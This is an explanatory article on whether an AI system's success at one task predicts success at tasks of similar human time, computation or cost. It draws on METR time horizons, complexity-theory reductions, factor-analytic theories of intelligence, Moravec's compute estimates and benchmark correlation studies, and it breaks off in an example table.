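# Does competence on one task imply competence on another? Transfer of AI capability between tasks with similar resource requirements

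## What the question means, and which resources are compared

Transfer of capability, in AI research, is the extent to which success at one kind of task goes along with success at another. Evaluators rely on it whenever they test a system on a few tasks and draw conclusions about the rest. Often the only link between the tasks is that they require similar resources. For example, if a system writes and debugs a program that would take a skilled programmer two hours, someone might conclude that it can also do other two-hour jobs, such as filing a complicated expense claim through a company's web portal.

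The conclusion does not follow. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research non-profit METR, lists each system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which METR predicts that the system succeeds half the time. METR itself explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean a system can do all the intellectual work a person could do in two hours, because most of the test tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, raised the same problem with an everyday example, asking why so many people still write their own emails, most of which take less than an hour, if systems can do hour-long tasks.

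Competence means reliable success on a defined set of tasks under stated conditions, such as which tools the system has and how long it may run. One finished program does not establish competence, because a system can succeed once without the underlying ability. It can also fail once because of a constraint that has little to do with ability. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, makes this point by separating competence from performance in a single instance. The reliability required depends on the job, and according to METR (2026), some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Evaluators usually estimate competence with a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule.

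### Three claims in one question

"Competence at task A implies competence at task B" can mean at least three things. The population claim is that systems that are better at A tend to be better at B. The single-system claim is that a particular system, which is good at A, is also good at B. The training claim is that training a system on A improves its results on B.

People slide from the population claim to the single-system claim very easily, and a small invented example shows why they shouldn't. Four systems attempt both tasks many times, with these success rates:

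| System | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 3% |
| Q | 70% | 5% |
| R | 80% | 8% |
| S | 90% | 12% |

Any system that beats another at A also beats it at B. Statisticians express this with a correlation, a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. For each system, one takes the distance of its A score (a) from the average A score (ā), multiplies it by the distance of its B score (b) from the average B score (b̄), and adds up the products. Dividing by the spread of the two columns gives the correlation:

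r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(b − b̄)²]

For the table, the products add up to 150 and the denominator is about 151.7, so r is 0.99. The population claim therefore holds almost perfectly, but S, the best system at A, fails at B 88% of the time. The formula first subtracts each column's average, so r does not reflect the gap between S's 90% on A and its 12% on B.

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) used existing benchmarks in several fields to estimate AI systems' time horizons, meaning the length of the tasks they can manage, measured by how long those tasks take people. Successive systems improved at similar rates in software, mathematics and operating a computer by sight, but their time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on the screen tasks than on the software and reasoning tasks.

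Systems can also be competent at both tasks without their scores being correlated. If four systems all score between 94% and 96% on both tasks, the small differences between them may be noise, with a correlation near zero. Hernández-Orallo (2019) stresses in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* that a general pattern of positive correlations depends on both the tasks and the set of systems being compared.

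A tendency across systems also does not determine how any two of them compare. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an overall index, with separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. Fable scored higher in software engineering, with 167 to Astra's 164, as Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

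A researcher can test the training claim by training one copy of a system on A, leaving another copy alone, and comparing the two on B. A correlation across released systems is a poor substitute, because a developer may train each new system harder on both tasks, and the scores would then rise together even if training on A did nothing for B. The training claim can also be true when the single-system claim is false. If training on A raises a system's success rate on B from 3% to 12%, the training has helped, but the system is still bad at B.

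### Ways of calling two tasks equally costly

A task's resource requirement is the time, energy and other resources needed to do it. *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (2016) called for a theory that would let researchers compare tasks and estimate these requirements. In practice, evaluators use several measures, and two tasks can match on one but differ widely on another.

Skilled human time is the most familiar resource. METR hires professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. This average measures how long the task takes a person, but AI agents (systems that take actions with tools over many steps) are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. It also depends on who the person is. METR's two-hour tasks take that long for a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knew the code would need less time.

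Money can mean the fee a client pays a human or the cost of running the AI. The fee has been a poor guide to which tasks are hard for AI, even though it seems as if it should track working time. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with prices attached, METR found no significant correlation between a job's price range and the success of OpenAI's o1 model. One of the main contributors to METR's time-horizon work wrote in 2026 that he still did not know why.

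The running cost depends on the system as well as the task, so a token count for a task applies only to the system that produced it. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark of 108 computer workflows, from paperwork to video editing, with a median human time of about 1.6 hours. On the same tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 and wrote 224,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per task, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost about $26 and wrote 37,000. Opus completed 20.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%.

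The computation an AI uses on a task can also differ from what human time would suggest. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models that had to answer without first writing out any reasoning, which sharply limits the computation behind each answer. Under that restriction, GPT-5.5 reached 50% success on questions that take people about three minutes. The older GPT-5, which was free to reason and use tools, reached the same rate on METR software tasks that take people over two hours. The two test sets differ, so the gap does not cleanly measure how much written reasoning adds, but human time alone clearly does not determine what a model can do.

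Another measure is the number of dependent steps, meaning steps that each need the result of an earlier one. METR points out that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could split them up. Debugging a complex system is harder to split up, because each repair exposes problems that make sense only to someone who followed the previous repairs. Models can fail much more often as tasks get longer. In one set of tests, *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) extended tasks in a simulated physical environment through four lengths, and the success rate of GPT-5-mini, a small 2025 model, fell from 93% to 41%, 26% and finally 7%.

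Counting steps is a difficult way to measure a task's length because repeated failures can make a run longer than the task requires. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, separate these two lengths and note that failures can turn twenty operations into eighty. They describe an agent that took 98 actions over 22 minutes but changed the outside world only twice, by renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. The agent then waited for a reply until the run ended. The action count would make this a long task, but most of the length came from the mistake.

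Another resource is working memory, the amount of information the solver must hold and update while working. Tasks also differ in the level of mental skill they require, which people or AI models can rate for each ability to produce a demand profile. Such ratings can mislead, because human intuitions about what is advanced may not apply to AI models. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) use the term "ability inversion" in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* for models that look strong on work people consider advanced but remain unreliable at counting or simple symbol manipulation. They add that one capability can support another without being sufficient for it.

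*OSWorld 2.0* includes an expense claim like the one compared with the two-hour program. The agent has to follow a tutorial, find the right amounts among untidy receipts, trace orders through an email account and a bank account, recover employee details from an old report, react to an email that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. A self-contained programming task might take a person as long, but it would involve far less scattered information, and nothing would change while the agent worked. In June 2026 the best system, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the benchmark's workflows and scored 54.8% when partial progress counted. It scored 83.5% on the older version of the benchmark, where a typical task takes a person about two minutes. Later systems have improved considerably on *OSWorld 2.0*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives a score of 72.6%, which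 suggests that even a large mismatch between tasks of equal length can disappear within a few months.

### From cost to chance of success

Hernández-Orallo lays out test results as a table like the one above, with a row for each system and a column for each task. Comparing columns across many systems gives the correlations between tasks. The single-system claim is about how success changes from task to task within one row. Averaging the row hides this variation. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, point out that two systems can have the same average even though one fails on trivial tasks and the other on the hardest. They therefore plot success against difficulty, which they define so that it rises with the resources a task needs.

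The standard way to draw such a curve comes from educational testing. An item response model gives each system an ability and each task a difficulty, both on the same scale, and makes the chance of success depend on the difference:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

If ability equals difficulty, P is one half. A system with ability 2 has a 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, chance of passing a task of difficulty 1. Statisticians estimate the abilities and difficulties from the table of passes and failures, so nobody has to decide in advance how hard a task is.

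In this model, a system is equally likely to succeed at two tasks of equal difficulty. Inferring success at the expense claim from success at the program then requires two assumptions: that tasks taking humans the same time are equally difficult for AI, and that a single ability governs success at both. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) relaxes the first assumption. It models a task's difficulty as the sum of a function of its human time, an amount shared with closely related tasks, and a remainder specific to that task. When the remainders are large, human time is a poor guide to how difficult any one task is for AI.

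Even within one field, tasks that take people about the same time seem to differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had an even chance of success on each of these tasks, six independent attempts at a task (the number METR now makes) would all have the same result only about 3% of the time.

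### Why evaluators need the inference

Evaluators have to infer competence on some tasks from competence on others because they can't test everything. A single pass of Claude Opus 4.8 through *OSWorld 2.0* costs about $7,800, at $72 a task, and a METR evaluation involves around a thousand runs and at least a week or two of work. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in METR's original set with estimated lengths between one and four hours, the range in which the leading systems of 2025 were advancing. METR estimates that measuring success at the 99% level would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of length.

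A sample can support firm conclusions about the set it came from. If a system answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test, it should answer about 60% of further questions from the same set, according to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). Success also shows that the system can do at least that much. But real work does not come from the test set, and according to the paper, it is unclear how far a capability seen in one context will carry into another. Performance may even be much higher in real conditions than in the test, which matters when the capability is dangerous.

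For ordinary office work, the error has lately tended to be the opposite one, of expecting too much of models. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two newer models and four others. None met the standard for an employee, including the two that ranked highest on Epoch's capabilities index.

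## What theory says about equal cost and shared ability

Computer scientists have long asked a similar question about problems instead of systems, which is whether a fast way to solve problem B also gives a fast way to solve problem A. It does if someone can quickly translate A into B, solve B, and quickly translate the answer back. Such a translation is called a reduction. Knowing only that A and B take equally long to solve doesn't answer the question, since they may be slow for unrelated reasons.

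### Translating one problem into another

Theorists measure the computation a problem requires by how the running time grows with the size of the input, n. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, so a list twice as long takes about four times as many steps. All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the classical methods take about n³ steps. For decades nobody managed to lower either exponent.

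Meanwhile, researchers in a field called fine-grained complexity worked out which other problems were linked to these two. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) define such a link exactly in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. Suppose the standard methods take a(n) steps for A and b(n) steps for B. A fine-grained reduction from A to B turns any method that solves B in b(n)^(1−ε) steps, for some ε above zero, into a method that solves A in a(n)^(1−δ) steps, for some δ above zero. A lower exponent for B therefore gives a lower exponent for A, though the improvement may be smaller.

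3SUM can be translated into the problem of finding three points on a line. Plot each number x in the list as the point (x, x³). The line through the points for a and b has slope a² + ab + b², and the line through the points for a and c has slope a² + ac + c². If b and c differ, these slopes are equal exactly when a + b + c = 0. So three of the points lie on one line exactly when three different numbers in the list add up to zero, and a fast method for finding three points on a line would also solve 3SUM quickly. Nobody knows how to translate in the other direction, because an arbitrary set of points need not lie on this curve.

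Many known reductions involving 3SUM go only in this direction. All-pairs shortest paths, by contrast, belongs to a large family of problems with reductions in both directions. The family includes finding the second-shortest route between two points and computing the distance between two tree structures, a measure biologists use to compare RNA molecules. If anyone lowers the exponent for one of these problems below 3, it falls below 3 for all of them.

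This happened in October 2026, when Alman and Vassilevska Williams published an algorithm that lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for all-pairs shortest paths. Anthropic's AI model Claude had discovered it while working on a problem in cryptography. The algorithm computes selected entries in the product of two long, thin tables of numbers. It speeds up both problems because earlier researchers had found reductions that translate them into problems of this kind. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) soon gave a simpler argument with weaker exponents, also using existing reductions.

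The speed-up spread along the known translations and largely ignored how long the problems had taken before:

| Problem | Exponent before | Exponent after | Known link to 3SUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | 2 | 1.9992 | – |
| Three numbers in arithmetic progression | 2 | below 2 | Translations both ways |
| Three points on a line | 2 | 2 | Only from 3SUM |
| Four numbers that add up to zero | 2 | 2 | Only from 3SUM |
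| Two vectors at right angles | 2 | 2 | None |
| MonoConvolution, a matching problem on three sequences | 1.5 | 1.4999 | Translations both ways |

Five of these problems had the same exponent, but only two of them improved. MonoConvolution had a lower exponent and also improved. Finding four numbers that add up to zero did not get faster, even though it looks almost identical to 3SUM and took equally long.

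The lack of a known reduction doesn't prove that none exists, but there is some evidence that the problem with right-angled vectors has no deterministic reduction to 3SUM. Alman and Vassilevska Williams cite a result that rules one out if a certain hypothesis about checking proofs is true. The same technique can also help with problems that have no known reduction between them. The new approach speeds up 3XOR, a variant of 3SUM with strings of zeros and ones, although nobody has reduced 3XOR to 3SUM.

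Translating an algorithm from one problem to another can also lose most of the benefit. The algorithm lowers the exponent by 0.0017 for a problem about triangles in networks, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams use to reach 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths. The exponent falls by about half as much for 3SUM and about a third as much for all-pairs shortest paths. For a list of a million numbers, lowering the exponent by 0.0008 would cut the work by about 1%, and the algorithm's overheads are so enormous that it may never be practical.

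This reasoning applies to an AI system only if the system can translate the new task into tasks it already does well, and has the resources to do so. Sometimes this is true. A model that reliably writes programs, for example, can multiply ten-digit numbers by writing a program to do it. But an AI system, unlike an algorithm with a proof of correctness, can fail at any step. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, and the system independently succeeds at each one 90% of the time, it completes the whole task only 35% of the time.

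### One ability or many overlapping ones

Psychologists approached the question from the other side. They had correlations between tests and wanted to know the cause. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others. He explained this by a single general ability, g, which contributes to every test, together with abilities specific to each one. In his model, the correlation between two tests is the product of their correlations with g:

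r(A, B) = r(A, g) × r(B, g)

If two tests each correlate with general ability (g) at 0.9, they correlate with each other at 0.81. If one of them correlates with g at only 0.3, the correlation between them is 0.27, even if both tests take an hour. So a general ability would not be enough to justify inferring competence on one task from competence on another that requires similar resources. Both tasks would also have to depend heavily on that ability.

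Godfrey Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, showed that the correlations could arise without a general factor. He constructed ten imaginary tests, each drawing on between 20 and 1,500 small factors, with no factor common to all ten. The correlations still formed roughly the orderly pattern that Spearman had taken as a sign of g. In Thomson's later theory, the mind has many small components, and two tests correlate because they happen to use some of the same ones.

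A simplified version shows how little equal cost implies. Suppose there are 100 components, which vary independently from one person or system to another, all by the same amount. Tests A and B each use 50 of them, and the score on a test is the sum of the components it uses. If the tests share k components, the covariance of the two scores (the amount by which they vary together) is k, because the other components affect only one score or neither. The variance of each score is 50. Therefore:

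r = k / √(50 × 50) = k / 50

The correlation between the tests is 0 if they share no components, 0.2 if they share 10, and 1 if they share all 50. Each test uses 50 components in every case, so its resource requirements stay the same.

If each test draws its 50 components at random, every component of A has an even chance of belonging to B. The expected overlap is then 25 and the expected correlation is 0.5. The overlap is between 20 and 30 about 97% of the time. *A gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) gives the general formula for the expected correlation under random draws, √(p × q), where p and q are the fractions of all the components that the two tests use. If one test uses a quarter of the components and the other uses all of them, the second requires four times the resources of the first, but the expected correlation is still √(0.25 × 1) = 0.5, the same as for the two equal tests.

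High resource requirements are more informative than equal ones. Two tests that each use 90 of the 100 components must share at least 80, so their correlation is at least 80/90, or 0.89. A test that uses 90 components and a test that uses all 100 have a correlation of 0.95, even though they use different numbers of components. An evaluator could apply this argument to two very demanding tasks, but only after establishing that both use most of the system's components. A long working time doesn't establish that, since a long task may use the same few components repeatedly.

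Tredoux thinks Thomson's model is too simple because it treats hard problems as ones that merely need more effort. Many hard problems consist of steps that depend on one another, and something has to organize them. This objection matters for competence because a system that lacks one of 50 equally useful components loses only about 2% of its score in a model where contributions add up, but always fails if the task needs every component.

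Correlations alone cannot settle whether Spearman's or Thomson's theory is right. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) revived Thomson's idea, and a later paper, *Measuring mental capacity*, concluded that the two models are statistically indistinguishable, even though they describe how the brain works very differently. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a set of research notes, suggests looking at the geometry of the scores instead. If a few factors produce the scores on many tests, only certain combinations of underlying scores are possible, whereas Thomson's model has no such limit if there are more components than tests. The notes present this as an idea that someone might develop. A general factor in AI benchmark scores would therefore be compatible with either one shared ability or many overlapping ones.

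Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, mutualism, in 2006, in which abilities help each other grow. For example, a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading then adds to the vocabulary. Two abilities can become correlated this way even if they started out independent and have no components in common. The explanation applies only if gains in one ability improved the other during learning, which need not have happened for two tasks that require the same resources.

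### Capability and generality

These theories explain differences within a group, but an evaluator often wants to know about a single system. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G*, defines generality for a single system. A system with limited resources has to concentrate them on some problems at the expense of others, which seems to rule out general intelligence, yet people and animals appear to have something like it. His solution is to call a system general if it can do a wide range of tasks up to a certain difficulty, regardless of how it does on harder ones.

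An average score cannot show this, and neither can the variation in the raw scores, because any system will do worse on harder tasks. Like Dhar and colleagues, Hernández-Orallo therefore plots success against difficulty. His curve, ψ(h), gives the share of tasks at difficulty h that the agent can do. He counts a task as done if the agent's expected success reaches a threshold, such as 70%, which separates real gaps in ability from random variation between attempts. The area under the curve is the agent's capability, and the other quantities follow from it:

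capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − capability²)

generality = 1 / spread

An agent that can do every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond has a capability of 5. Its second integral is 12.5 and its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0, so its generality is infinite. An agent that can do half of the tasks at every difficulty from 0 to 10, and none beyond, also has a capability of 5. But its second integral is 25 and its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5, so its generality is 0.2.

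For the first agent, one success at difficulty 4 guarantees that it can do every other task of that difficulty or lower. The second agent may have passed the same test, but it has only an even chance of being able to do another task of the same difficulty. Repeating the test doesn't help, because the agent consistently fails the same half of the tasks. We can safely infer that a single system can do one task from its success on another of equal cost only if the system is highly general and cost is a good measure of difficulty.

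The second condition can fail while the first holds. Hernández-Orallo's definition of generality works with any measure of difficulty that gives a finite area, including the minimum resources needed to solve a task. How general an agent looks can therefore depend on the measure used. GPT-5's results on METR's two-hour tasks are mostly all-or-nothing, so its generality is low when difficulty is measured in human time. It might look more general under a measure that better reflects what makes a task hard for a model.

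Generality is also different from dividing effort evenly. Suppose a system has ten hours of running time for ten tasks, each of which takes it two hours. If it divides the time evenly, it finishes none of them, and if it spends two hours on each of five, it finishes five. Yet it may be able to do any one of the ten, given two hours. A failure caused by a shared budget is little evidence of incompetence, so evaluators need to fix the resources available for each task.

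Limited resources also affect which abilities a system acquires. Hernández-Orallo argues that, with the same resources, a species is more likely to evolve to cope with two undemanding situations than with one demanding situation, if all three are equally common. More generally, when difficulty reflects effort, an agent reaches a given capability with the least effort by mastering easy tasks of every kind before any hard ones. This gives some reason to expect generality, but it assumes that the situations are equally common and that effort on one kind of task takes about as many resources as effort on another. A developer who cares mainly about programming has no reason to follow this pattern.

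If every member of a group is fully general, the tasks will correlate across the group. Hernández-Orallo calculates an average correlation of about 0.47 between individual tasks when difficulties and capabilities follow the same normal distribution, and above 0.99 when tasks are randomly grouped into tests. But tasks can also correlate across a group whose members aren't general. If copies of a perfect agent are made to fail at random at different rates, say 10%, 30% and 50%, their average scores will show a perfect general factor, although none of the copies meets the definition of generality. Correlations between benchmarks therefore can't show that a particular system is general.

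### From the retina to the whole brain

The most famous argument of this kind treats computation as the resource. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated how much computing power would match human abilities, starting from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He estimated that the retina detects edges and movement at a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need a billion instructions per second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the brain would take 100 trillion instructions per second, which he expected cheap machines to reach in the 2020s.

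Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about one-thirtieth of this power when playing chess. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, which would fit the estimate. This is weak support, because he had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency. If Deep Blue had needed ten times the power, an efficiency of one-third might have seemed plausible too.

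The extrapolation assumes that the retina only detects edges and movement, and that the rest of the brain does about the same amount of computing for its size. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, doubts both. The retina also anticipates motion, adapts to different lighting and signals when something expected fails to appear. It is more specialized than most of the brain and changes less with experience. Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain by weight, number of neurons, number of connections or energy use gives factors from a thousand to a million. This puts the whole brain at between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ calculations per second using Moravec's figure for the retina, or between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ using estimates from neural networks that predict the retina's output better.

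Carlsmith puts most weight on a different method, which counts the signals passing between neurons. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. The main weakness of Moravec's argument as a forecast of ability is that someone still has to write or train that software, even when there is enough computing power to run it.

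The economist Robin Hanson raised a related objection in comments published with Moravec's essay. Moravec's examples of progress were chess, image analysis, speech recognition and handwriting recognition. Hanson said many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they seemed limited by computing power. These researchers worked instead in fields that seemed limited by how much their programs knew, and Hanson saw no particular reason to expect faster machines to bring the same progress there. Moravec replied that most of human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of both computing power and knowledge.

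Later systems allow a rough test of the argument. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, published by Epoch AI, estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, or 10²³ to 10²⁵ over the first 30 years of life. The rate is about the same as that of one H100, a leading AI chip of the time. By late 2024, the leading AI systems had used more computation than a brain does in those 30 years, and far more data, but people were still better at many tasks. Erdil concludes that the brain uses better algorithms for those tasks. AI systems do better on others. For example, many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them. Similar amounts of computation had produced very different abilities, depending on how efficiently each system used the computation for each task.

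### Moravec's paradox

Moravec expected machines to match people at some abilities before others. He pictured human abilities as a landscape that rising computer power slowly floods, with arithmetic and memorization in the lowlands, chess and proving theorems in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and dealing with other people on the peaks. Moravec's paradox is that perception and movement, which people find easy, have been hard to automate, while formal reasoning has been easy. In Erdil's example, people find it hard to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but easy to draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the first in the 1950s and matched people at the second only in the 2010s.

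Moravec argued that evolution has had longer to improve old skills such as seeing and walking, so engineers have more to catch up with. Erdil considers this explanation incomplete, because basic communication is old too, yet computers can exchange far more information than people can. He adds a second condition, that being better at the skill must have given a large advantage in survival or reproduction. Communicating well was of little use to an animal whose neighbors communicated badly, so there was not much pressure to improve.

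One difficulty is that people learn many of their skills during their own lives. According to Erdil, they have to, because the human genome holds at most about 400 megabytes of information, while the connections in the brain may hold around 100 terabytes. Evolution therefore cannot have specified each connection. It could only have shaped the brain's overall design and the way it learns, and Erdil argues that it did this much more thoroughly for some skills than for others.

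The same theory explains why people misjudge what is hard. Strong selection leaves little variation, so nearly everyone can see and walk well, and people assume that such common skills are easy. Mathematics impresses them because the best mathematicians are far ahead of the average person. Erdil infers that if people have practiced a set of skills for equally long, AI should tend to master the ones with the largest gap between the average person and the best first. He regards this as one signal among several, because the amount of training data also matters and the evidence is thin.

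In December 2024 he predicted that AI would be relatively early to automate abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, software engineering, and writing or composing, and later to automate the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. Claude's discovery of the 3SUM algorithm, in a session with no human input, fits the first part of the prediction. But this is a single success, and mathematics also suits AI because computers can check proofs, a reason unrelated to evolution.

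If Erdil is right, equal human time is a particularly bad guide when one task relies on old skills and the other on new ones. For example, an hour of plumbing draws on perception and movement that evolution refined over hundreds of millions of years, while an hour of algebra draws on much newer skills. Human time should be a safer guide when both tasks rely on equally recent skills and have similar amounts of training data. Erdil still believes that brains and artificial neural networks work on similar principles, and that the history of natural selection hides a correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI that would otherwise be easy to see.

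## Correlations between benchmark scores

Researchers have applied Spearman's method to AI, with language models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. They usually find a strong general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across benchmarks. But many of these studies mix models from different years, which can produce a general factor on its own because newer models tend to be better at almost everything.

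### How to extract a general factor

Suppose a table has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Some benchmarks are harder than others or spread the models out more, so a researcher first puts the scores on a common scale:

z = (score − average) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures the spread of the scores on that benchmark. A model that is one standard deviation above average gets a z of 1, whether its raw score is 30% or 95%. The researcher then calculates the correlation between every pair of benchmarks, so five benchmarks give ten correlations.

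The researcher then summarizes as much of the table as possible with one number per model, a weighted sum of the model's z-scores. The weights are chosen to make this sum vary most from model to model, with the constraint that their squares add up to 1. The resulting sum is the first principal component. Its weights are the leading eigenvector of the correlation matrix, and its variance is the matrix's largest eigenvalue.

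Each standardized benchmark has a variance of 1, so K benchmarks have a total variance of K, and dividing the component's variance by K gives its share. If every pair of benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, this works out as:

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.5, the first principal component accounts for 75% of the variance in two benchmarks but only 52.5% in 20. Percentages from studies with different numbers of benchmarks are therefore hard to compare, and a high percentage may be partly due to using few benchmarks.

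Even unrelated scores have a first component, so researchers need to know how large it would be by chance. One method, which psychologists call parallel analysis, is to shuffle each benchmark's column of scores separately, thousands of times. This keeps the scores but destroys any relationship between benchmarks. A component counts as real only if it is larger than 95% of those from the shuffled tables. This test matters a great deal in small samples. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that, with eight models and four benchmarks, the first component explained 61% or more of the variance in 5% of shuffled tables.

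Principal components have another weakness, which is that they absorb quirks of single benchmarks, such as confusing instructions. Factor analysis tries to keep these separate. Like Spearman's model, it splits each score into a general part and a part specific to the benchmark:

score = loading × general ability + remainder

The loading is how strongly the benchmark depends on the general ability, and the remainder contains the benchmark's quirks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) prefers factor analysis for this reason. The method doesn't require models to think like people. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) uses it to look for skills shared between tasks, and describes the analogy with human testing as mathematical rather than cognitive.

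### From three factors to one

The early results disagreed. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. Three factors explained the scores best, accounting for 82% of the variance. The team interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (predicting the next piece of a text). With so few models, the statistical fit was predictably poor, at 0.70 on an index where 0.90 is the usual minimum. A second method, better suited to small samples, produced much the same three groups of tasks.

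Burnell and colleagues also found a sign that one ability can improve as another gets worse. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modeling (−0.50). This makes sense because the training teaches them to give useful answers instead of the most likely continuation of a text.

A year later, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) found one dominant factor in a much larger sample. The study started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. All the correlations between the 12 tests were positive, averaging 0.73, and the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Among people, mental tests typically have an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor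 accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance.

Part of this difference comes from the tests. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in school and professional subjects. Three of those nine tested general knowledge and correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99. None of the 12 covered spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that such a narrow selection may have inflated the general factor. AI tests are also less noisy than human ones, because a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63.

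More recent studies also point to one large factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. In *One Capability or Many?*, the first principal component accounted for 79% of the variance on a set of benchmarks for leading models. One statistical criterion would have kept four factors, but the paper notes that such criteria favor any factor that improves the fit, even one that explains very little.

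Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which compare the order of the models instead of their exact scores. Across 17 benchmarks (its description also gives the number as 15), the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If scores follow a normal distribution, the better of two models on one benchmark is also better on the other about 80% of the time when the correlation is 0.79, and about 75% of the time when it is 0.68. Results on one benchmark therefore predict the order of models on another only slightly better when both are in the same category.

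*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the capability they are supposed to test. Scores on benchmarks of the same capability correlated no more closely than scores on benchmarks of different capabilities, among both older and newer models. If this is right, a model's score on one reasoning benchmark predicts its score on another no better than it predicts its score on a benchmark of some other capability.

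### Correlations between tasks of similar cost

These studies grouped benchmarks by subject and did not match them by the amount of computation they require. The closest to a matched comparison is an Oxford thesis by Kearns (2025), *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, which covers 4,395 models on 19 groups of short puzzles and questions from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. The models did not write out any reasoning. The test recorded only which answer each model assigned the highest probability, so a given model needed roughly the same amount of computation for each question, apart from differences in text length.

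The rank correlation between pairs of the 19 groups averaged 0.64 but ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. The highest was between questions about a table of penguins and questions about a list of colored objects, both of which require a model to look up properties in a list. The lowest was between judging whether a statement about sports is plausible and working out who is telling the truth in a chain of accusations. Both of these tasks have only two possible answers, so weak models can score about 50% by guessing, which probably lowers the correlation. Even so, groups that required similar computation could be weakly or strongly correlated, and what the questions asked the model to do mattered more.

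### Mixing old and new models

An invented example shows how a mixture of generations can distort a correlation. Four models take two benchmarks:

| Model | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 20 | 30 |
| Old 2 | 30 | 20 |
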